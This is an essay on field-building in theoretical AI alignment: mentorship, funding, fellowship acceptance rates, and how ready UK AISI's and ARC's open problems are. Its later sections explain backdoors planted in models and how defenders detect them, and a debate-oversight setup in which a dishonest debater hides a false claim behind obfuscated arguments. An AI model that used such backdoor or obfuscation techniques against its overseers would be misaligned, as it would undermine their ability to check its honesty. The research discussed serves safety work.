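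Gietelink Oldenziel argued that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up very specific knowledge over a long time, and that outsiders struggle to tell these groups from ones that are wasting their time. He therefore recommended thinking like a venture capitalist and making a wide range of very specific bets. Ammann also wanted many approaches, but directed at a fairly narrow set of leading questions. She had seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without being able to connect them to AI risk.

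MacDermott suggested "Reverse MATS" as a use for two capable staff and 500,000 dollars. An experienced academic from a subject such as information theory would take on a junior alignment researcher as an assistant, and the two would look for a connection between their subjects. The assistant could spot mistakes that alignment researchers know well, such as assuming that a trained model's goal must be the signal it was trained on. Gietelink Oldenziel added that academics are persuaded to change subject by ideas rather than money. They have to believe that a problem is tractable and interesting, and that their particular methods can make progress on it. But somebody has to formulate the problem quite well before an outsider can judge whether their methods apply, so recruiting experts to find new questions already requires some of the skill in formulating problems that is supposed to be missing.

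A commenter on the dialogue was disappointed that it had spent so long on mentorship and grants without examining any technical problem. The commenter argued that field-building has to depend on which problems are important and tractable, even in a field still looking for a paradigm. A paradigm forms when researchers with different viewpoints develop a sense of which problems matter, try many approaches to them, and find one that solves several. The commenter thought that hoping instead for newcomers to bring completely new agendas showed an unwarranted "level of helplessness". One participant agreed.

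But even the problems the commenter suggested discussing were not very precise. One was to find a sound notion of "goals with limited scope", which people have all the time and which might help design AI systems that accept correction. The commenter admitted that nobody could yet say exactly what such a notion should satisfy. So the list would have contained research directions as well as problems, although a newcomer would at least have known what researchers in the field wanted to understand.

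Others in the same discussion disagreed. One thought the field needed more people who were simply puzzled by agency. They argued that emphasizing particular alignment problems would make everyone think alike, and that Darwin, Faraday and Shannon had all begun with open-ended exploration. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* similarly recommends letting schools of thought multiply when every existing theory has deep flaws and experiments may be dangerous, though it concedes that alignment may lack the resources or time for this. With a few dozen theorists, ten schools would have only a handful of members each.

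The disagreement is partly about when to think about usefulness. Another commenter compared the work to climate science, where someone may choose a topic because it could help to limit climate change but spends most days trying to understand how the climate works. Researchers can use an agreed list to choose a topic and still choose their own methods. Altair's test cases could also be a compromise, since two theorists with incompatible agendas could still compare how their definitions apply to the bottle cap. They would more easily agree that a definition must handle the cap than on which problem matters most.

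### Whether more researchers would pose more problems

Those who think researchers are scarce can reply that even if formulating problems is the hard part, researchers have to do it, so a field with more researchers should get more problems. Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace expressed the hope behind this argument when they wrote that one of the new researchers might be only a year away from the crucial insight.

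How well the reply works depends on how many recruits can do it. Let $q$ be the share of researchers who can pose important problems, $g$ the number of such problems that each of them poses in a year, and $f$ the number that each of the other researchers solves in a year. New problems keep up with the solvers if

$$q\,g \geq (1-q)\,f$$

If $f$ is 0.5 and a problem-poser produces one problem a year, a third of all researchers must have the skill. If each produces three, one in seven is enough. If only one researcher in 50 has it, that person must produce more than 24 important problems a year to keep the other 49 occupied. These numbers are again illustrative, and nobody has measured $q$ in alignment.

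A high $q$ is plausible if the skill is common among experts in other subjects and transfers to alignment. Irving hopes for roughly this from economists and physicists, and Wentworth from physicists. UK AISI's safety case sketch could raise $g$, because a small team can reuse the method, but only if the proposal being sketched deals with the difficulties that matter. If debate fails for a reason the sketch leaves out, the method will keep producing problems, but none that address that failure.

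The reply also works if people can learn to pose good problems. Benson-Tilsen recommends inventing a complete design for a safe AI system and then looking for the fundamental reason it cannot work. He thinks beginners should do this exercise five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He has mentored people in several settings but says he doesn't know how well it went. In the comments on Altair's agenda, one person argued that judgement about what to research should not be mysterious and that people can acquire it with enough effort, while another said that nobody really understands what it is or how to get it. The few people who report trying to teach such skills have published no results that would settle the matter.

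Recruitment can fail even when the newcomers are capable. A researcher who must show results after six months of funding has good reason to choose a problem somebody else has already made tractable. If the field rewards that choice, ten times as many researchers may produce ten times as many answers to existing questions but very few new questions. In the discussion of the postmortem, a physics student who asked how to enter the field worried about this. Benson-Tilsen replied that MATS would push the student towards easier problems. Someone speaking for MATS defended its mentorship but agreed that some fellows should have a year or two to explore without applying for another grant.

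If the ability to pose important problems is rare and hard to teach, hiring more people will still find some who have it, but this is expensive. At a rate of one in 50, a funder would have to support about 50 researchers to get one more person with the ability, and the other 49 would spend much of their time on less important questions. Identifying that person beforehand would be far cheaper, but the advocates disagree about whether to look for broad technical knowledge or a tolerance of long confusion. Entrance tests such as the one Kosoy planned measure how well applicants solve problems set by others.

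## The case that supervision and money are scarce

According to a third view, plenty of able people already want to work on alignment, but too few senior researchers have time to supervise them and too few organisations can pay them. If this is right, a recruitment drive would mostly add to the number of people waiting for a place, and a better list of problems would help only those who already have a supervisor and a salary. Most of the evidence comes from AI safety as a whole, where experimental work dominates, and theoretical work has fewer mentors and posts.

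### The argument in 2021

A 2021 post, *How to turn money into AI safety*, began from a rumour that donors had more money for AI safety than they could find good uses for. Its author, who claimed no expertise in funding, wrote, "Talented people aren't the bottleneck right now," and later explained that many talented people wanted to work on alignment but were doing something else. In the author's view, these people needed training in current research and groups that could employ them, and funders needed better ways to tell good applications from bad ones.

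These shortages sustain one another. A new employee needs supervision from someone who knows the work and has the organisation's trust, so an organisation can hire only a few people at a time. Funders rarely have the staff to assess strangers, so the founders of a new organisation need a reputation, which they usually get by working at an existing one. New research groups can therefore form only as fast as existing groups produce people able to start them. The author wanted established organisations to start growing immediately, because the number of people they could absorb later would depend on how many they had already trained.

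Among other things, the author proposed that research organisations offer training posts of two to five years, long enough for trainees to produce work that was mainly their own. But anyone who supervises trainees gets less research done, so a funder would have to pay for the supervision specifically. A commenter who did alignment research without a permanent job said that funders and employers judged people by their research, so time spent on mentoring or writing a textbook made the next grant less likely. The shortage of mentors may therefore be partly due to a lack of money for mentoring.

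The post gave no figures for how many talented people could not find a place. One commenter had met at least two, including one of the top French students in machine learning, who had applied for many positions. Another objected that a field without a paradigm needs a special kind of talent that is hard to recognise, and asked whether the author thought that kind was abundant. A third warned that large sums would reward people for impressing funders, since nobody knew how to measure good alignment research. Someone replied that scarce money has the same effect, because each rejected applicant learns to imitate whatever funders seem to like.

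### What employers told MATS

MATS has twice interviewed people who hire and fund AI safety researchers. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held 31 anonymous interviews and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors create research agendas, and iterators carry them out, usually by running many experiments. Amplifiers manage people and projects.

Almost every kind of employer wanted iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments and hoped to hire experienced people to work through it. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, while those with ten to thirty wanted amplifiers most. Small organisations had little use for another connector, because most had formed around one founder's ideas. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. In the discussion that followed,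 one of the people behind the study said that each agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money.

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews, and its main finding was a shortage of supervisors. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations could not develop them. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people before the mentoring suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed very little supervision. They gave more weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the applicant than to interviews or publications. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

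The organisations still mostly wanted iterators, though over half of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. They also wanted research taste, meaning the ability to pick a promising direction and plan a project of the right size without constant guidance. Research taste is close to the ability to formulate problems, which Wentworth and others think the field lacks.

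Both studies summarise conversations and give no checkable counts. MATS chose the organisations for the second study from its own knowledge of the field, and one person conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since it trains people for these employers and asked for donations at the end of the report. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

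A more basic limitation is that employers report shortages in the jobs they have or plan to create. One reader of the 2024 study said that asking organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. So low demand for people with new agendas doesn't show that the field already has enough good questions.

The studies also offer little evidence about theory. The first study reports few openings for theoretical research unconnected to current AI systems. A mathematician who writes rigorous versions of Kosoy's existing ideas does much the same job for theory as an iterator does for experiments, but the large employers in the survey had no backlog of such work.

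### Acceptance rates and empty places

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring. Its author had been in the field for only four months, so asked more experienced people for feedback. According to the author's own research, which was unpublished at the time, many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The author also expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, but did not explain the estimate.

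Acceptance rates differ between programmes. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, estimated MATS's rate at about 5 to 8 per cent, based partly on hearsay. Fellowships have also been adding places. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year, and Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

Jobs have probably grown much more slowly. The 2025 headcount and growth rate for technical AI safety imply about 130 new posts a year, which would mean at least fifteen graduates for each. This ratio is rough, because the headcount leaves out most academics, some graduates attend several fellowships, and others return to a degree or fill a post someone has left. But even with five times as many openings, there would be at least three graduates for each. This suggests that the field as a whole has more junior researchers than it can employ,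 though it doesn't show how many of them could do good research.

A low acceptance rate doesn't show that supervision and money are scarce either. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places, so the acceptance rate is 3 per cent. If 300 of them could do the work, the programme has to reject at least 270 capable people, and more mentors and places would put them to use. If only 30 could do it, and the programme picks them correctly, extra places would stay empty or go to people who couldn't use them.

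Acceptance rates also understate applicants' chances when people apply to several programmes. If the same 1,000 people apply to ten programmes that each accept 3 per cent, there are 300 places between them. A second application can take little extra work. yeedrag recommended putting effort into the general MATS application because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can reuse their answers. Applying to MATS itself took yeedrag 22 hours, including 13 on the separate applications to individual mentors.

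Unfilled places are better evidence than the number of applicants, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A programme with more good applicants than places would be expected to fill every place. For governance fellowships, the author suggests that too few applicants may meet the basic requirements, which would mean that qualified people are scarce even though many people apply.

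But a programme can also have empty places because it cannot tell which applicants are suitable. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and the programme has 40 places. A lenient test passes 80 per cent of the suitable applicants and 5 per cent of the others, so 40 suitable people pass along with about 48 unsuitable ones. A mentor who has time for only two fellows may not accept those odds. A stricter test passes 40 per cent of the suitable applicants and 1 per cent of the others, so 20 suitable people pass along with about ten unsuitable ones. The programme then has about ten empty places, even though it has turned away 30 suitable people.

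One reason to prefer the stricter test is that supervision is scarce and a mentor's time is hard to replace. The selection methods are also weak. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, staff at fellowships with thousands of applications have very little time for each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Some employers MATS interviewed said a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others would have preferred four-week trials, which could test four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

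Programmes could settle much of this by publishing how many rejected applicants had met their standard. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes privately telling those applicants that they met it, so that they apply elsewhere, and sharing their names between programmes if they agree. For theory, programmes would need a separate count of applicants who had proved original theorems, because the general acceptance rates don't show how many there are.

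### Kosoy's cancelled programme

Kosoy's attempt to train theorists in 2025 tested the supply of all three inputs: suitable applicants, time to mentor them and money to pay them. She planned to take two to four participants from 31 May to the end of August. She would send applicants a mathematical test in early April and tell them the result in early May. Participants would study her agenda, choose a project from her list, and work alone or in a group.

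Kosoy intended to do most of the mentoring herself, through weekly video calls and written messages in between. She would also hold a two-week workshop for the participants in Israel or Europe and pay for their travel and lodging. Participants would receive a stipend, and the best would be leading candidates for further grants or positions that she hoped to create, but she couldn't promise anyone a job.

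When she cancelled the programme for lack of funding, she suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS, a fellowship that pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors.

The programme had a willing mentor and a set of projects, so money was the immediate constraint. The sum was probably small by the standards of the field. Three months of stipends for four people would have cost 48,000 dollars at the rate PIBBSS later offered, 4,000 dollars a month each, not counting travel or Kosoy's time. Donors may have lacked the money or thought that other projects deserved it more.

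More money would have helped only up to a point. Kosoy was the main mentor and planned for at most four people, so a budget for forty would have required other mentors who knew her theory. If only one applicant could have passed the test, the next constraint would have been a shortage of suitable applicants.

The lack of money might partly explain the modest interest in the programme. A postdoctoral researcher in another area of mathematics would take a risk by spending a summer on a theory that few employers know, with no position waiting afterwards. A secure two-year post might have attracted people who would not apply for a three-month programme, so we can't tell from this programme how many mathematicians would join if theory offered ordinary academic careers.

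Kosoy later offered a version of the mentorship through the PIBBSS fellowship for the summer of 2026, with the same requirements as before. PrincInt, which runs the fellowship and was itself formerly called PIBBSS, offered three months in London with a stipend and help with housing, so Kosoy no longer had to raise the stipends or organise a programme of her own. But she could offer exceptional fellows a further paid position in her research group, CORAL, only if it had the funds.

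CORAL's earlier funding shows why a small group funded this way can't easily promise someone several years of employment. Kosoy listed five sources for the group's spending in one year, including a British government research agency and a lottery that pools donors' money. MIRI and one of the other funders had made their grants to her personally rather than to the group.

### Who could supervise more theorists

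Kosoy's theory has very few possible supervisors. An older page for the agent foundations stream at MATS lists her as its only mentor. If a strand of research has to train its own future supervisors, its size limits how fast it can grow. Let $m$ be the share of theorists who can supervise, $s$ the number of newcomers each of them trains in a year, and $p$ the share of newcomers who become capable researchers. If nobody leaves, the yearly growth rate is

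$$g = m \times s \times p$$

Suppose a quarter of theorists can supervise, each takes two newcomers a year, and half of the newcomers succeed. The number of theorists then grows by 25 per cent a year and increases tenfold in about ten years. If each supervisor takes four newcomers instead, it grows by 50 per cent a year and increases tenfold in a little under six years. These illustrative figures are optimistic, because a newcomer usually needs several years of experience before supervising anyone else.

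A strand can grow faster if it borrows supervisors from outside, and UK AISI's way of stating problems makes this easier. When a question about debate is stated in terms of complexity theory, a doctoral student can work on it under one of the complexity theorists whom universities already employ. These professors can tell whether a proof is correct and whether the student is making progress, but they may not know whether the result matters to safety, so the student would still need some contact with alignment researchers. Infra-Bayesianism lacks this advantage because no comparable group of outside experts knows it.

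The Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto, and PrincInt advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in mathematics for AI safety, with both mathematicians and AI safety researchers as mentors. The topics included the geometry of how neural networks learn, and the salary was 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars. Such a post gives a mathematician time to learn the subject without leaving academia, though the contract is short.

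In *Researcher (expression of interest)*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invites people to visit for one to three months and expects to offer full-time work to between a third and a half of them. It will offer a full-time post straight away only to people with a visible record of research. Most salaries are between $150,000 and $400,000. So at least one theory group can pay well and still expects to make offers to no more than half of its carefully chosen visitors. A shortage of capable researchers would explain this, although some of the visitors may simply suit another kind of theory better.

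### More money, and too few people to allocate it

By 2026, far more money was available for some theoretical work. In July, Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the previous month. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. The sum is 400 times what CORAL had spent in a year, although Resolution does experiments as well as theory and plans to automate part of its research.

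Money on this scale makes the supply of people more important. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, a weak source for this detail, $52 million of the grant, about a third, depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Resolution drew some of its first researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory. Moving theorists between organisations doesn't increase their number, and could leave their former colleagues with fewer mentors.

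The nonprofit Resolution said in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it would use a small part of the grant to fund good alignment research elsewhere. But most recruitment money is for AI safety in general. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into the field, raised 50 million dollars from Coefficient Giving for two years, while Kosoy asked for money for a third researcher and received none.

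Funders now describe a shortage of people to give the money away, much as the 2021 post did. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says the funder expected to direct about a billion dollars from its main donor into AI grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving had closed an open call for proposals because it lacked the staff to both run the call and search for missing projects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety.

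General grantmaking experience may not be enough to judge theoretical work. A critic of Coefficient Giving held three calls with its staff and concluded, in a comment on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, that the organisation could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly did not. The critic attributed this to most of its grantmakers lacking a detailed technical understanding of those parts. This is one critic's impression, but a proposal about infra-Bayesianism is hard to judge without knowing the mathematics, and a funder that can't judge it may well prefer one it understands.

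Hiring an experienced theorist as a grantmaker would help, but it would take that person away from research and mentoring. A grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said this loss is usually huge when senior people move into grantmaking, and may outweigh the benefit. In a strand of research with only a few experts, the person best able to choose which newcomers to fund may also be the only one able to teach them.

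## How ready the published problems are

In the May 2025 post where it spoke of ten times as many theorists, UK AISI also admitted that its open problems were not all ready: "many of these are not concrete enough to work on yet". Both statements could be true if the list of problems is long enough. How many people could work on the published problems depends on how ready those problems are for a newcomer to start on.

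### The no-coincidence conjecture

Two of the most precise problems that UK AISI named came from ARC, whose programme depends on neural networks having mathematical explanations. ARC expects such explanations to exist because of a principle, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, rather than the expected 10, mathematicians would think there had to be an explanation.

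The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* restates this idea as a conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into another string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output, so the input can always be recovered from the output. ARC says that a circuit on $3n$ bits has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros.

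A count shows how surprising $P$ would be in a random circuit. Suppose the circuit shuffles its inputs as thoroughly as a random permutation would. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does the same. The chance that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

With $n = 20$, this probability is roughly one in $10^{455{,}000}$. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with $n^2$ layers of small gates, which allows at most about $10^{70{,}000}$ different circuits at this size. Even someone who examined all of them should not expect to find one that has $P$ by chance.

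Some circuits do have $P$, but for a reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that a short hint can always point to a reason of some kind. More exactly, it conjectures that there is a checking algorithm, the verifier, which reads a circuit together with a hint, called the advice string. The verifier runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. It must meet two conditions:

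- For every circuit that has $P$, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The second condition lets the verifier accept some circuits that lack $P$. For example, by a similar count, about 37 per cent of the circuits that leave the first $n$ bits alone and scramble the rest should have $P$. The verifier has to accept those, and it may accept the other 63 per cent too, because circuits of this kind are very rare among random ones. An advice string is therefore evidence that a circuit has $P$, but not necessarily a proof.

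ARC needed several attempts to get this far. Its first version was about ordinary circuits that always output 1. It failed for two reasons. Many deep random circuits give the same output whatever the input, so always outputting 1 was no coincidence. A verifier could also succeed without any hint by trying a few random inputs. A second version, about circuits that never output all zeros, fixed only the second problem. A newcomer today can skip this work and start from a statement in which every term is defined.

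The conjecture itself looks hard to settle. ARC points out that if "99 per cent" were changed to "100 per cent", the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a yes-or-no question has short checkable proofs of "yes", it also has short checkable proofs of "no". The 99 per cent version follows from that claim, so refuting ARC's conjecture would show that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. Proving the conjecture may be even harder. ARC thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property $P$ by chance. UK AISI's list of problems in complexity theory nevertheless includes "Prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture".

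So a newcomer would have to try for an easier result. One could try to refute the conjecture assuming a widely believed statement in cryptography, as complexity theorists often do. One could also look for a verifier that probably works, which ARC considers realistic even if nobody can prove that it does. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) gives a third kind of result, showing that with one plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

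Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a first step from circuits to neural networks. A network with random weights is a useful substitute for a random circuit only if its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise, a striking pattern in them would not be surprising. They showed that in very wide networks this independence depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. The outputs become independent as layers are added exactly when this function averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not meet this condition. By their formula, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added.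 Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output fixes the problem.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a new setting for the conjecture. The new coincidence to explain is that no input in a given set produces an all-negative output. They don't claim to have settled this version. Their networks are untrained, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth.

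ARC has moved on from the conjecture, which it formulated in 2023. According to a note on the version posted for discussion, ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. In 2025, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, it turned to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Sampling is bad at finding rare failures. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the new goal has produced many concrete technical problems. This supports the view that researchers create problems as they work, but it also means that a newcomer who takes a problem from an old list may be working on something that the people who posed it have stopped pursuing.

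### Backdoors and learning

The other ARC problem is about backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently on one particular input, the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined what it means to defend against one by means of a game, played with some fixed class of functions:

1. The attacker chooses a function from the class and a distribution of inputs.
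2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, which disagrees with the first on the trigger but agrees with it on almost all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time algorithm can win this game with high probability whenever the two functions differ on a small enough share of inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could also swap the original and altered functions, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

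Efficient learnability is an older notion, which learning theorists call PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can usually produce a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples of its inputs and outputs.

Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender collects examples from the function it has received, learns a new function from them, and compares the two on the suspicious input. A small sample will probably contain none of the altered inputs, so the new function should resemble the original. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote.

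Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the reverse is false. Specifically, their conjecture 5.4 is that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which much of cryptography relies on), some class of quickly computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They have proved a version in which the functions can consult a shared source of random bits. In that version, any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no near-copy to use, and the functions' values are too random to learn. The remaining step is to replace the random bits with a pseudorandom function, which imitates randomness using a secret key, but two different keys might give very similar functions. They thought that adapting the proof "might not be too challenging".

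Few problems in alignment are as ready as this one. A student of cryptography, or perhaps an AI system that proves theorems, would have an exact statement, a finished proof of a closely related result and a known obstacle. But Christiano and colleagues regard the class in their proof as contrived and are more interested in a natural one, which UK AISI also asks for. That version of the problem is semi-formal because "natural" has no definition, though Christiano and colleagues suggest the class of Boolean circuits with very few layers as a candidate.

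Christiano and colleagues also give one natural example in which defence is faster than learning, though it doesn't prove the conjecture. A decision tree asks a series of questions about its input until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. An attacker who changes a shallow leaf changes the answer for many inputs, so if a backdoor affects few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. Random inputs rarely go that deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one uniformly random input in a million needs 30 or more questions. The defender therefore only has to check how deep the input's leaf is. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because the defender examines how the function arrives at its answer.

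Academic cryptographers work on similar questions. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, studies how to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, using fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch. The paper shows that this is impossible without some restriction on the distribution of inputs. Cryptographers chose to study backdoors independently, which suggests that outsiders can work on this part of alignment without much reformulation.

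### Obfuscated arguments in debate

The obfuscated arguments problem, one of the gaps in UK AISI's argument for debate, was semi-formal when Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had turned up in experiments. Debate already had a formal setting in complexity theory, but theorists still had to choose which arguments the rules should accept and how much computing power an honest debater might need.

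*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the claims is false. But to find out which one, he would have to factor the number, and a widely used encryption system is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently. Under the old rules, Bob had to choose a claim to attack, so he would usually pick a true one and lose.

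Under the new rules, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination, but never has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim that she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, until the claims are simple enough for a human to judge. Alice earns points if Bob's later estimates, or the human's verdict, show that he was wrong in the direction she predicted.

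In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each has a 10 per cent chance of containing it, which makes the main claim false by his estimate. When Alice picks a range, it probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same again inside that range, the next error is about one point. She gains very little because she can't locate the flaw either.

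The theorem has two halves. A debate has $d$ levels of subclaims, and $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. For the first half, suppose Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is not too sensitive. Then an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. The second half needs neither assumption. For any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

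$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small error. If Alice is right only half the time, Bob can hold her to about half of what honesty would have earned. She can therefore only get the full reward by being right nearly always.

Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows rapidly with $q$, the number of subclaims at each level, because it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The amount also grows as $\eta$ shrinks.

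The assumption about sensitivity, called stability, is the main restriction. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps is more fragile. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho$ is 10. In a debate with three levels, trainers would need on the order of 64 debates to get a useful signal from the drug argument and 1,000 to get one from the proof.

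If Alice is honest but can only find unstable arguments, the protocol may reject them, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. Nobody knows whether a better protocol could work without requiring stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. It constructs him using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and getting those would take exponential computing power, so nobody could run it. Training would have to produce him some other way. The original problem has thus become several more precise ones, most of which are now on UK AISI's list.

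### Two of Kosoy's topics

Kosoy described her research directions as shovel-ready and gave nine sample topics. Each is just a name, such as "String machines" or "Infinitary bridge transform", without a question, so a newcomer would have to find the question before starting work.

UK AISI has published a problem about string machines, a proposed language for stating hypotheses about the world. The problem is to determine whether there is a language in which a computer can find the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis, and also calculate how much reward the agent should expect to lose while learning. This is trivial unless the language must also be able to describe a wide range of worlds, since a language that could describe only ten simple worlds would easily qualify but be useless. A newcomer would therefore have to define which worlds the language must cover, which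 is probably the hardest part of the project.

Another topic is the learnability of decision rules for credal sets, which represent vague beliefs. Suppose an agent believes only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent. It could choose the action with the best worst case, or the one it would regret least. Before asking which of these rules an agent can learn to apply well, a newcomer must define success. Weather records give a single frequency of rain, not a range, so the researcher has to say what fact about the world the agent is supposed to have learned.

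Kosoy's participants would have had help with these choices. She offered mentoring, a reading list and recorded lectures, and she said the projects were comparable in difficulty to five that her earlier MATS fellows had completed. With that help, a topic could become a semi-formal problem that a mathematician might finish in a summer. For a reader who saw the nine topics on a web page and had no access to Kosoy, they would still be research directions.

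### Grading one of UK AISI's pages

UK AISI's page on computational complexity theory divides its problems into nine areas, with 34 numbered subproblems. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many are ready, so the tally below is original. Each subproblem gets the grade of its most precise question, and a question counts as formal only if the papers UK AISI cites define all its important terms.

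| Area | Formal | Semi-formal | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate protocols | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Independence of evidence | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prover-verifier games | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Small circuits on top of heuristic functions | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Provable correctness and provable honesty | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unexploitable search | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Backdoors | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Heuristic arguments | 1 | 1 | 0 |
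| New paradigms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 17 | 14 |

The three formal subproblems are the no-coincidence conjecture and two questions about prover-estimator debate: whether Bob could manage with less computing power, and whether constructing him really requires exponential time. The research directions include "Are there good protocols for training a prover?", which has no criterion for "good".

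For seven of the 17 subproblems in the semi-formal group, a newcomer could start from a published model or a proposed definition. One is to restore counterarguments to prover-estimator debate without making obfuscation possible again. Another is to define honesty as a weaker property than correctness, and UK AISI offers a first guess at a definition. For the other ten, someone would first have to build the model, for instance by deciding what separates an intentional mistake from an accidental one.

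On this count, ten of the 34 subproblems, or about 30 per cent, are well specified. A strict grader might accept only the three formal ones and a lenient grader all 20 in the first two columns, but either way a large part of the list is not ready. UK AISI made its admission about the list in its post, but it also applies to this later page.

Eight of the ten ready subproblems build on prover-estimator debate. They are precise because one paper defined a protocol and proved a theorem that others can now try to improve. At least one of UK AISI's questions about backdoors is much vaguer ("What other methods could work against backdoors?"), even though UK AISI cites a paper with exact definitions. If prover-estimator debate proved unworkable, most of the ready problems on the page would matter much less.

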